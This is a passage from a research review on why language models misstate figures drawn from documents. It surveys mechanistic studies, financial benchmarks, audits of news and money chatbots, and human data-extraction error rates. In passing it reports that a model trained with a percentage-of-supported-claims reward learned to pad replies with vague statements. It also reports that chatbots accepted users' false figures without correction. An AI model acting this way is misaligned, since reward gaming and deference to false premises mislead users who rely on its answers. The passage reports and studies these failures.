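Sun and colleagues blame attention that is spread too thinly. To write the next token, a model gives every earlier token *i* a score *s*ᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weightᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The denominator grows with each token in the text. If the right token scores 5 points more than each of *n* others, its weight is about 148/(148 + *n*), which is 94% with 10 competitors, 60% with 100 and 13% with 1,000. Tokens similar to the right one are rare in ordinary prose but common in a column of figures.

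The remedy in *SepSeq* is to put a line break after every few numbers, which draws attention to the current segment. This produced an average relative increase in accuracy of 35.6% across nine models. The increase does not prove that thin attention was the cause, because the questions were about lists, such as the position of the largest number, and the line breaks may also have helped the models count. Sun and colleagues point out that using a calculator or a program doesn't remove the problem, because the model first has to copy the numbers into it.

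Wen and colleagues offer another explanation. A model could copy the 400th symbol by working out its position in the input. Or it could take the last few symbols it wrote, find the same sequence in the input, and write whatever comes next there. The second method needs no counting, but it fails when the sequence occurs in several places. They inspected small models they had trained and found a mixture of the two methods. They also proved that a network with only two layers can copy by position, so the weakness seems to come from what training favours rather than from a limit of the design.

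Wen and colleagues then tested this by changing how models encode position. Models normally record each token's position as a single number, but they gave each token a row and a column, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line share a column. They trained small models with each encoding on the same text and then on the same copying examples. A model with 350 million parameters correctly copied 8.7% of highly repetitive strings about 2,000 tokens long with the usual encoding and 92.2% with the new one. At 4,000 tokens, the figures were 0% and 75.5%. This is good evidence that the encoding of position causes copying failures in small models, though the largest model they trained had only 1.4 billion parameters.

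If large models also locate what to copy by matching nearby text, they could make selection errors in ordinary documents, such as copying a number from a trial report's interim table instead of the final one. None of the three studies tested this.

### How numbers are split into tokens

Another possible cause is the way models split numbers into tokens. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, give the example of 1,100, which can become the three tokens "1", "," and "100". No single token then represents the size of the number, and the model has more tokens to get right.

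Deng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn text into the numerical representations of meaning that search systems compare. These models did worse with decimals, large integers and numbers containing commas, all of which are more likely to be split into several tokens. Most did slightly better with "twenty-four" than with "24", perhaps because the words are common tokens. However, the numbers most likely to be split also have more digits and appear less often in training text, so the comparison can't show that splitting causes the worse performance.

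Wen and colleagues prevented splitting in their binary test by choosing symbols that each model reads as one token. The models still made copying errors, so splitting cannot be the only cause. In the test by Haque and colleagues, the models that split numbers into the most pieces did worst, but the extra length is a simpler explanation than confusion between the pieces.

### A bias towards small digits

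When a model is unsure of the next digit, it may choose the most common one. In many collections of real-world figures, a number begins with digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and *Benford's Curse* reports a similar skew in a large collection of training text. The researchers tested whether six open models had learned this skew, using seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose correct answers contain every digit equally often. All six models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The skew was even stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer.

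The researchers traced the preference to neurons in the network's last layers, some of which make the model more likely to write a particular digit. The neurons' combined effect on each digit closely matched how often that digit appeared in the training text, with a correlation of 0.949. The researchers then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. In one problem, a model had miscopied 14100 from an equation as 14110. With the neurons off, it wrote 14100. In another, it had divided 5,856 by 366 and got 161. With the neurons off, it got the correct answer, 16.

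Switching off the neurons changed accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points across 16 combinations of model and task, raising it in 11 and lowering it in 4. On linear equations, it corrected 5.05% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers but raised accuracy by only 0.68 points, so about 4.4% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong. Almost any disturbance to a model will fix some answers and spoil others, so the corrected examples are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers treat the experiment as evidence that the neurons cause errors, but they do not claim that the training text caused the bias, since proving that would require training models on altered text. They also studied only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

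Digit bias could help explain why a model turned 508 patients into 108, but not why it turned 23 into 32, which contains the same digits. It may also affect which number a model chooses. When the researchers asked a Llama model to double the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, it used 1.81 instead of 8.26. In general, the model identified the last number more accurately when it was made of low digits than when it was made of high ones.

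### Copying from the answer's usual position

Worked solutions normally end with the answer, and small models rely on this pattern even when the last number is wrong. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) had three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters solve school maths problems step by step. Liu then edited the written steps, fed them back and let each model state only the final answer. In one version, Liu kept correct steps that ended with the right answer, then added a sentence giving a wrong one. The Qwen and Llama models copied the wrong number 87% to 95% of the time.

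Giving the models a wrong answer lowered their accuracy more than giving them no answer. When Liu replaced the right answer with a wrong one and left the earlier steps correct, Qwen answered 7.6% of the problems correctly and Llama 8.4%. When Liu cut the text off before the answer, so the models had to finish the work themselves, Qwen got 39.9% right and Llama 18.3%. The models could do some of the remaining arithmetic, but rarely did it when there was a number to copy.

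Wording mattered as well as position. When the final sentence said that the answer was a certain number, Qwen copied that number 89% of the time. It copied the same number 45% of the time when the number stood alone, and 21% when the word "Note" introduced it. Gemma, the third model, copied the wrong number in only 12% to 19% of the cases that Liu could test.

Liu changed one thing at a time, so the causal evidence is strong, but it comes from arithmetic rather than retrieved documents. Larger models were also much harder to mislead. Qwen with 7 billion parameters copied the wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama with 8 billion did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the number. The equivalent for a grounded answer would be a passage that discusses both groups in a trial and ends with "the event rate was therefore 8.0%". A small model asked about the drug might repeat the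 8.0%, which would be a selection error. This is plausible, but Liu did not test it.

### When memory and the document disagree

A model may also state a number from its training instead of the one in the document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured this with six models of the time. They wrote about 1,300 questions, roughly two thirds of them with numerical answers such as drug doses, Olympic records and years. They asked each question first without a document, to get the model's answer from training alone, and then with a document that was either unaltered or had the answer changed. To change the answers, they multiplied most of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century.

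| Model | Memory right, document altered: gave remembered answer | Memory right, document altered: gave document's answer | Memory wrong, document right: gave remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 4.1% |

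In the remaining cases the model gave some third answer. These figures include the questions about names and places.

Wu and colleagues wanted models to notice bad sources, so they counted following an altered document as a mistake. Numerical fidelity requires following the document, so judging the models by that standard nearly reverses the ranking. Claude Opus had the best overall accuracy in *ClashEval*, at 74.3%, but departed from the altered document in about 69% of these cases, compared with 39% for GPT-4o.

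The last column is closer to ordinary use, where the document is usually right. In that column, models gave a wrong answer from memory in 4% to 7% of cases, and an answer that matched neither memory nor the document in another 6% to 17%. These rates apply only to questions that the model would have got wrong from memory, and current models may behave differently.

Models accepted small changes to a figure more often than large ones. From memory, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg, while the original document gave 30 mg. It accepted 30 mg, and also 45 mg when the researchers put that in the document, but it went back to 20 mg when they put in 3, 12 or 300 mg. Memory might therefore protect a user against some extraction errors, such as the interest rate of 1100 per cent in the Gujarat accounts, but less against a plausible wrong figure. The models also followed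 the document more often when they were less confident of their own answer. So the error of replacing a document's figure with a remembered one should mostly affect well-known figures, because a model is unlikely to remember a number that appears in a single hospital chart.

### Search that barely registers numbers

Some selection errors start in the search step, before the model sees the document. Deng and colleagues tested how well embeddings represent numbers. They wrote 1,000 finance questions, each with two candidate answers that differed only in the number. In one example, the question is who owns more than 15% of a company, and the candidate answers are that an investor owns 20% or 5%. A good embedding of the question should be closer to the 20% answer. Across 13 embedding models and 18 number formats, the right answer was closer 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

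Average accuracy was 62% with numbers such as 0.8, but exactly at chance with four-digit integers. Accuracy fell as the number of significant figures rose. An embedding model trained for finance did no better than the general model it was based on.

The embeddings contain some information about size, but the models use it badly. gte-Qwen2-7B chose correctly for 67% of the questions that asked for a value above some threshold, but only 35% of those that asked for one below it. Most of the 13 models showed this pattern, which is roughly what we would expect from a model that leans towards the larger number whatever the question.

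This test is harder than most lookups because the system has to compare a value with a threshold. Users more often ask for a labelled figure, and the words of the label help the search. When several passages share those words, though, as the interim and final tables of a trial do, the embedding gives little basis for choosing between them. That may partly explain why keyword search beat embedding search on the Gujarat accounts. But Deng and colleagues tested only the ranking of two short sentences, not the answers a complete system would give, so the link from weak embeddings to misstated numbers is an inference.

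### How training changes the errors

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found that practice with numbers can make a model misstate more of them. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on 1,000 examples of financial writing and another on those examples plus 500 financial questions and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each version summarised 240 financial texts, half of which contained no absolute amounts. A program flagged any amount of money in a summary that it could not find in the source text.

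| Training | Summaries with an invented amount | Texts without amounts | Texts with amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.4% | 0.8% | 11.7% |
| Financial writing | 82.5% | 96.7% | 69.2% |
| Financial writing, questions and calculation | 90.8% | 90.0% | 91.7% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last version, which does not match the paper's tables. The 5.4% for the original model is probably too high, because the program flagged correct amounts that the model took from real company filings.

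The financial writing caused most of the damage. The trained models had memorised stock phrases and inserted them whatever the text was about. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the summaries from the first trained version, and the amount "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of those from the second. The additional training made things worse only for texts that contained amounts. The program never flagged the original model on artificial texts of this kind, so the increase in the rate from 58.8% to 95.0% is probably real.

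To check whether the larger quantity of training explained the increase, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries, a smaller share than either of the other versions, though partly because it sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. The kind of material therefore seems to matter more than the quantity. But Li and Liu added the questions and the calculation exercises at the same time, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the increase.

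Training on calculation exercises did improve the model's calculations. A version trained only on these exercises came within 1% of the right result on 16 of 50 financial problems, while the original model did so on none. The exercises always called for a number, and none taught the model to leave one out when the text didn't supply it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a model for that kind of restraint. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes the highly scored ones more likely. For each reply, their system retrieved web pages on the topic, and a second model looked for contradictions between the pages and the reply. A reply scored 1 if the second model found none and 0 if it found any, so a reply with one contradiction scored the same as a reply with ten. In long replies by Qwen3-8B, the share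 of false claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%.

Much of the improvement came from making fewer claims. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On short factual questions where it could decline to answer, the trained model more often said that it did not know, and it was right more often when it did answer. A reward based on the percentage of supported claims also reduced false claims, to 40.6%, but the model learned to pad its replies with true but vague or irrelevant statements, and its scores for general helpfulness dropped.

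The results do not carry over directly to grounded answers, because the model wrote from memory. Chen and colleagues used the web pages only for scoring and did not report on numbers separately. The same reward could be calculated from documents given to the model, but it penalises only contradictions. An invented cash-flow figure would still earn the full reward if the documents contained nothing about cash flow, and the models that Li and Liu trained made this kind of error.

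### Which causes fit which errors

Changing a suspected cause and observing the result gives stronger evidence of causation than comparing models or kinds of numbers. The table separates these two types of evidence.

| Cause | Error it could produce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching nearby text to find the place | Omission, transcription or selection | Intervention for copying, in small models; untested for selection |
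| Splitting numbers into tokens | Transcription | Correlation only |
| Preference for small digits | Transcription, derivation, sometimes selection | Intervention on neurons, with little net effect; correlation for selection and for the role of training text |
| Copying from the answer's usual position | Selection | Intervention, in arithmetic by small models |
| Memory overriding the document | A remembered number in place of the source's | Intervention, in models from 2024 |
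| Embeddings that barely register numbers | Selection, through the wrong passage | Correlation with number format; effect on answers inferred |
| Training that always calls for a number | Invention | Intervention, in one model |

Remembered and invented numbers fit none of the three classes because they do not come from the source, so evaluators need a separate category for them.

Derivation errors are the least well explained. Digit bias accounts for a few of them at most. The calculation exercises show that practice can reduce these errors, but they don't show why the errors occur. No digit-level cause would explain an error such as writing "3.5%" for a fall of 3.5 percentage points.

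Selection errors have several plausible causes, but the intervention experiments used strings of symbols and school arithmetic problems. A direct test would give a model the same report with and without a near-duplicate table, ask the same question each time, and count how often the answer came from the wrong table.

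## Financial documents and assistants in public use

The copying experiments gave models a clean list. In ordinary use, analysts want a figure from somewhere in an annual report, and members of the public ask chatbots questions without supplying a document. Benchmarks built on financial documents fix the source, so researchers can tell which step went wrong, but the designers choose the questions and usually prefer ones with a single short answer. Audits of public assistants cover the products people use, including their search engines. But auditors usually grade whole answers, so a single percentage can count miscopied numbers together with outdated sources and missing caveats. None of the audits described here compared the assistants with people answering the same questions.

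### Recovering hidden figures from annual reports

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*FAITH*, 2025) hid numbers in the annual reports of 453 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and asked language models to restore them. The model received a sentence from management's discussion of the results with one figure blanked out, the sentences before and after it, and all the tables in that part of the report (about 19 on average). It wrote out its reasoning, then the missing figure with its unit.

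This is a fair question only if the tables determine the figure. Financial experts examined 1,124 figures from nine other reports and judged that 300 could be worked out from the context. Three models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the same figures and unanimously called 287 answerable. The experts agreed on 276 of those. The researchers therefore limited the main set's 2,406 questions to figures that all three models called answerable. In the expert-labelled set, that filter would have removed 24 of the 300 answerable figures, probably harder ones, and kept 11 that the experts thought had no answer. If the main set is similar, nearly 4% of its questions are faulty, which is about the same as the best model's error rate.

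The researchers sorted the questions into four types by the work they require. In a direct lookup, the answer is in one table cell. A one-variable calculation compares the same item across periods or categories, such as revenue growth. A two-variable calculation combines two items, such as profit and revenue, and a many-variable calculation needs at least three items or several steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 16 models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

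| Model | All questions | Direct lookup (1,606) | One variable (635) | Two variables (135) | Many variables (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6 | 97.0 | 82.6 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2 | 91.1 | 90.4 | 77.8 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 80.7 | 70.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 81.3 | 84.1 | 80.6 | 66.7 | 30.0 |
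| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 73.5 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 47.8 | 49.9 | 43.7 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0 | 34.7 | 40.9 | 53.3 | 10.0 |

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 are inconsistent. Its scores for the four classes, weighted by the number of questions, average 92.2%, but its overall score is given as 95.6%. The other rows are consistent. If the 82.6% class score is a misprint, it should probably be about 96%. If the overall score is the misprint, Claude's lead over Gemini almost disappears.

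Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the best models get 10% to 20% of multi-step calculations wrong. That range comes from ten questions, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from below 1% to 45% for Gemini and from 3% to 56% for Claude. The expert-labelled set contained eight more multi-step questions, of which Gemini missed two and Claude five. Over all 18, Gemini made 3 errors and Claude 7, so multi-step calculation does seem to be harder, but the sample is too small to treat 10% to 20% as a measured rate.

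These questions may also be easier than typical multi-step problems. The researchers classified each question in the main set by a vote among the models that answered it correctly. Twenty questions that no model answered correctly therefore have no class, and some of them may have needed several steps.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and several weaker models did better on two-variable calculations than on direct lookups, so accuracy did not fall steadily as the calculations became more complex. This is possibly because combining two items often gives a percentage, while a looked-up amount needs the right magnitude. Llama 3.3 70B often wrote answers like "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting this error alone would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

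The overall score also depends on units such as the dollar sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right value for 97.8% of the questions but the right unit for only 93.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right value for 95.8% and the right unit for 98.7%. An answer of "150 million" fails if the report has "$150 million", though few readers of a US company's accounts would be misled. Gemini got 2.2% of the values wrong, about half of Claude's 4.2%.

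A model can use only correct inputs and still give a wrong answer. In one question, a property fund had paid a hidden amount for 90% of a venture, which bought the Mohawk Commons shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the shopping centre's price. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a table that attributed $7.2 million of the debt to an 18.1% stake, and from this it calculated a total mortgage of $39.7 million. It subtracted the mortgage from the price to get $22.4 million, then took 90% of that to get $20.2 million, which matched the figure in the report.

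### How FAITH decides that two numbers match

FAITH's matching rule first converts both figures to plain numbers, so "$1,230 million" and "USD 1.23 billion" match. It then takes the precision of each number from its last non-zero digit, rounds both numbers to the coarser precision, and accepts the answer if they are equal.

The rule rounds both numbers to the precision of the less precise one before comparing them. If the report has 1.23 billion and the model answers "1 billion", both round to 1 billion, so the rule accepts an answer that is 19% too low. It would also accept "14%" where the report has "10%", because it treats 10 as a number rounded to the nearest ten.

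The same rule can be too strict. In the Mohawk Commons example, $7.2 million divided by 18.1% is $39.78 million, which Gemini truncated to $39.7 million. Without that truncation, the final answer is $20.1 million, which the rule would reject even though it is as good an answer as the table's rounded figures can support.

The leniency probably raises FAITH's scores only slightly, since filling in a blank rarely calls for rounding. It would matter more in a summary, where models round freely. Memorization could also have raised the scores, because the companies filed these reports in 2024 and some may be in the models' training data.

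The study of company filings by Zhu and colleagues, which included GPT-6 Astra, is better evidence about the models of late 2026 than FAITH, whose scores are not a guide to those models.

### When the system must find the document first

FAITH gives the model the right part of the right report. In *T2-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues measured what happens when a system has to find the right document among thousands. They took 23,088 questions and 7,318 extracts from three older datasets. Each extract is about a page of text and tables from a financial report. Most of the original questions made sense only to someone with the page open, so the team used a language model to add details such as the company and the year. Experts checked a sample and judged that 12% of the original questions and 93% of the rewritten ones had a single correct answer without the page.

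The researchers tested two freely downloadable models, Llama 3.3 70B from 2024 and QwQ-32B from 2025, with several search methods. The table gives Llama's results, and QwQ's were within 1.2 percentage points of them.

| What the model received | Right document included | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 5.1% |
| Top three documents from embedding search | 39.8% | 35.8% |
| Top three from embedding and keyword search combined | 49.4% | 40.9% |
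| Top three from a search of summaries, as summaries | 46.4% | 22.2% |
| Top three from a search of summaries, in full | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| The right document | 100% | 72.7% |

With the best search method, 59.1% of the answers were wrong. The search missed the right document for 50.6% of the questions, and the model rarely knew an answer from memory, so missing documents were involved in about four fifths of the errors. Even with the right document, the model got 27.3% of the questions wrong, so perfect retrieval would have lowered the error rate by 31.8 points, or just over half.

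Summarising the documents also made the model's answers much less accurate. Searching through summaries found the right document slightly less often than the combined method did. The model then answered 39.5% of the questions correctly when it read the full documents, but 22.2% when it read only the summaries. The search results were practically the same in both cases, so the summaries must have left out figures that the model needed. Any system that condenses documents before answering from them could lose figures in the same way.

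To study the writing step, the researchers examined 1,583 wrong answers that the models gave when they had the right document. Most came from arithmetic mistakes, misread values or unnecessary reasoning. Roughly a tenth came from faults in the benchmark: about 6% from the rewriting of questions, which had usually turned a question about an amount into one about a percentage, and another 5% from original questions that were unclear.

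T2-RAGBench's scoring also hides errors of sign and scale, because it ignores the sign and any power of ten and then accepts an answer within 1% of the right one. It would therefore accept 1100 per cent when the correct Gujarat interest rate is 11.00, or a loss of $5 million when the correct answer is a profit of $5 billion. This may partly explain why Llama 3.3 70B scored 72.7% on T2-RAGBench when given the right document but only 37.0% on FAITH, where magnitude errors lowered its score by about 20 points. FAITH also gives the model much more text to search through.

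The 41% doesn't predict how current products will perform, because Strich and colleagues used compressed versions of both models and gave them the results of one search, while current agents can search repeatedly. Better search software also helped. OpenAI's embedding model placed the right document among the first five results for 57.4% of the questions, compared with 49.7% for the model used in the main tests. The more durable finding is that readers can learn little from a score for the whole system about how well the model handles numbers, unless someone also tests the model with the right document.

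### Audits of answers about the news

Public assistants search the open web, so an auditor doesn't control the documents they use. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published an audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). Every broadcaster graded answers to the same 30 questions, and some added local ones (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, 2025). The journalists graded the answers in June and July 2025, so the results describe the assistants of that time.

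They found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user, in 45% of the answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that serious sourcing faults were more common, at 31% of answers, and that 76% of Gemini's answers had significant issues of some kind, largely because of its sourcing. The often quoted 45% is therefore a poor guide to how often the assistants get facts wrong, let alone numbers.

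The assistants seemed to be improving. In a BBC study published in February 2025, 51% of answers to the BBC's questions had significant issues, compared with 37% in the later EBU study, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The German broadcaster DW reports that in the earlier study, almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors of their own. That figure comes closer to measuring how faithfully answers reflect their sources, but it covers every kind of fact, not only numbers.

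The toolkit divides accuracy problems into eight types, none specific to numbers. It therefore gives no rate for misstated figures, though it includes several examples of them.

| What the assistant stated | What was true |
|---|---|
| NATO has 30 members (Copilot) | It had 32, but the assistant cited an article from 2023 |
| There had been seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe" (ChatGPT) | There had been seven in the UK alone |
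| Climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events (ChatGPT) | Only 29 of the 219 had enough data, and climate change intensified 25 of those |
| Vladimir Putin has been president for 25 years (Perplexity) | He had led Russia for 25 years, but for four of them as prime minister |

The last three answers attach a genuine number to the wrong thing, as the models did in the company filings. The weather answer is the most misleading, since 25 of 219 is 11% and 25 of 29 is 86%. The NATO answer matched its source, but the source had gone out of date. None of the answers contains a miscopied digit. The EBU chose these examples to illustrate its categories, so they don't show which faults are common.

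#### Sorting the errors by cause

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on frequency, because the researchers classified every wrong answer. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots questions in six languages about that day's BBC News stories. The chatbots ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini, and all could search the web. Each of the 2,100 questions had five possible answers, and for many the correct answer was a specific figure, date or quantity. The chatbots chose correctly 88.1% of the time overall, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

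Three language models then assigned a cause to each of the 1,497 errors by majority vote.

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| Found the information but gave a badly formatted answer | 9.2% | 1.1% |
| Overrode the source with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% | 1.0% |
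| Attached the fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Confused periods or dropped a qualifier | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Language models misread the right source in 49 of 12,600 answers, or 39 per 10,000. This is close to the pooled rate of 29 per 10,000 for people keying data from forms. The models' rate rises to 2.3% if we add answers in which they overrode the source, chose the wrong entity or period, or dropped a qualifier. Neither figure is a true rate of misstated numbers, because some questions asked for names or places, and the three models that classified the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them.

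Multiple-choice options also protect a chatbot from some mistakes. If it misreads 23 as 32 and 32 is not among the options, the mismatch can prompt it to reread the source. On one day in April 2026, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the options, and accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without. They classified the causes of errors only for the multiple-choice answers, so it is unknown how many of the additional errors were misstated numbers.

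Some errors from the second-largest cause would pass a fidelity check. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, gives the example of a question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article put it at 7%. The chatbot found an English-language industry site that put it at 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. That answer is wrong by the audit's standard, but the number came from the document the chatbot retrieved. Finding the Hindi article would probably fix this error, but replacing the model might not.

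Some chatbots changed figures that they should have repeated. One article gave a distance of 35.76 km, which a chatbot reported as 40 km. Another gave the length of the India-Bangladesh border as 2,500 miles, which a chatbot reported as 4,096 km. Suzgun and colleagues describe this as converting a figure to a standard equivalent, but 2,500 miles is 4,023 km. The standard length of the border is 4,096 km, so the chatbot probably replaced the article's figure with a better-known one.

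The answer key also dropped qualifiers from some numbers. In one question the correct option was "C$5m" although the article had "less than C$5m", and in another "more than 34%" had become "34%". The researchers scored such questions literally, which could penalise a careful answer. They also wanted to compare the chatbots with human readers, but found it too difficult to run both tests while the news was fresh.

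#### Outdated figures and repeated questions

A chatbot may answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested for this in its 2026 benchmark. For the benchmark's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

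Many of the answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented an outdated figure or policy as current. They also presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it. Daily repetition is the main strength of the design, since a single test would record an inconsistent chatbot as simply right or wrong. However, ten weeks of daily testing would produce about 1,500 answers per chatbot to only 22 questions.

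In Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot said political parties must declare donations above £7,500, but the threshold had risen to £11,180 in November 2023. An auditor who marks this answer wrong has to open the cited page to tell whether the chatbot copied an outdated page correctly or relied on its memory. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better check against the source would catch an error from memory but not a correct copy of an outdated page.

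### Audits of answers about money

Financial questions should reveal more numerical errors because their answers contain many rates, limits and deadlines. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (September 2026) tested 18 models on 121 questions about British personal finance, including pensions, tax and debt. Saturn asked each model every question five times, producing 10,890 answers. The company sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has an interest in showing that general chatbots are unreliable.

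Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that the 17 models still in use passed 43% of the time on average. The pass rate was 54% on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on hard ones, which combined several tax rules with precise figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, passed 61% of the time overall and 33% on the hard questions. The best free model, ChatGPT-5.6 Luna, passed 44% of the time.

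These pass rates are low partly because an answer had to contain every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If an answer needs eight such items and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently, it will pass only 43% of the time. The models in Saturn's test may therefore have gotten most individual items right despite their low average pass rate.

Most of the failures were omissions. In 18.4% of failures, or about one in ten of all answers, the model left out a required figure, limit or deadline. Another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1% and outdated rules 2.3%. Randall does not itemise the remaining 36%, which could include wrong amounts and faulty calculations, so the study gives no rate for misstated numbers. The article also does not state whether the models could search the web, so we can't tell which errors came from a source and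 which from memory.

The consumer organisation Which? scored answers much more leniently than Saturn did when it tested five chatbots on money questions. It gave each answer up to 20 points for accuracy and up to 20 for each of four other qualities, such as clarity and relevance. An answer with a completely wrong amount could lose every point for accuracy and still score 80 out of 100. Saturn fails an answer for one missing deadline, so the scores from the two tests can't be compared. Which? also reports that Meta's assistant got both the time limits and the amounts wrong in its answer about compensation for delayed flights.

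Sometimes the wrong number comes from the user. TechRound, a technology news site, reports that the consumer group Which? deliberately asked a question with the wrong annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, giving it as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed that advice could have broken the tax rules.

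Suzgun and colleagues tested this weakness more systematically by altering one fact in each of 100 news questions. The four chatbots had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false premise 64% of the time. One altered question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave a figure of 53%, but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. A program that only searches the article for the number would pass an answer of 53%, because the error is in the attribution.

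## Comparisons with human data extraction

Medical reviews allow a comparison with people, which the audits of public assistants lacked. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents heart attacks, and often pools their results in a meta-analysis. Someone reads each paper and enters its results in a table, a step called data extraction. Researchers now give language models the same papers and blank tables. The task resembles writing a grounded answer, because the reader has to find the right patient group, outcome and time point before copying a number.

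The comparison is indirect. Most of these studies score the model against a table that people extracted and agreed on, so they don't measure how often people make mistakes. Human error rates come from separate experiments on other papers. Any mistake left in the table also counts against a model that read the paper correctly.

### How often people make mistakes

The most quoted human error rate is about 30%. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, cite it for one person extracting data alone, at any level of experience. An error in that experiment was "any small discrepancy from the reference standard", which covers much more than misstated numbers. It includes omitted items and could include loosely worded descriptions.

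*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) gives medians from what appears to be the same experiment. Depending on experience, people made an error in 24% to 28% of items. They entered inaccurate data in 12% to 16% and omitted data in 10% to 14%. Since omissions don't misstate numbers, the better human baseline is the inaccuracy rate of about 15%, though it also covers text. That is more than twice the pooled rate of 6.57% for abstracting patients' charts, although the counting rules differ. In a pilot study by Saldanha and colleagues, numerical results had the highest error rate of any kind of item.

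Review teams usually guard against extraction errors in one of two ways. In double extraction, two people extract the data independently and then resolve their differences. In single extraction with checking, one person extracts the data and another checks it. Buscemi, Hartling and colleagues (2006), in *Single data extraction generated more errors than double data extraction*, compared the two methods on 30 trials. Single extraction with checking produced 21.7% more errors, while double extraction took about 50% longer. Mathes and colleagues call the 21.7% a "risk difference" in their text, which would mean percentage points, but their table labels it a relative difference, and Saldanha and colleagues also read it that way.

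In a pilot study with only four extractors, double extraction left about 18% fewer errors than extraction with a check, a modest gain. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% to 90% of keying errors that double entry removes, because Buscemi and colleagues' baseline was data that a second person had already checked. Two people who read the same ambiguous paper can also easily make the same wrong choice, which rarely happens when they type from a clean form. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students.

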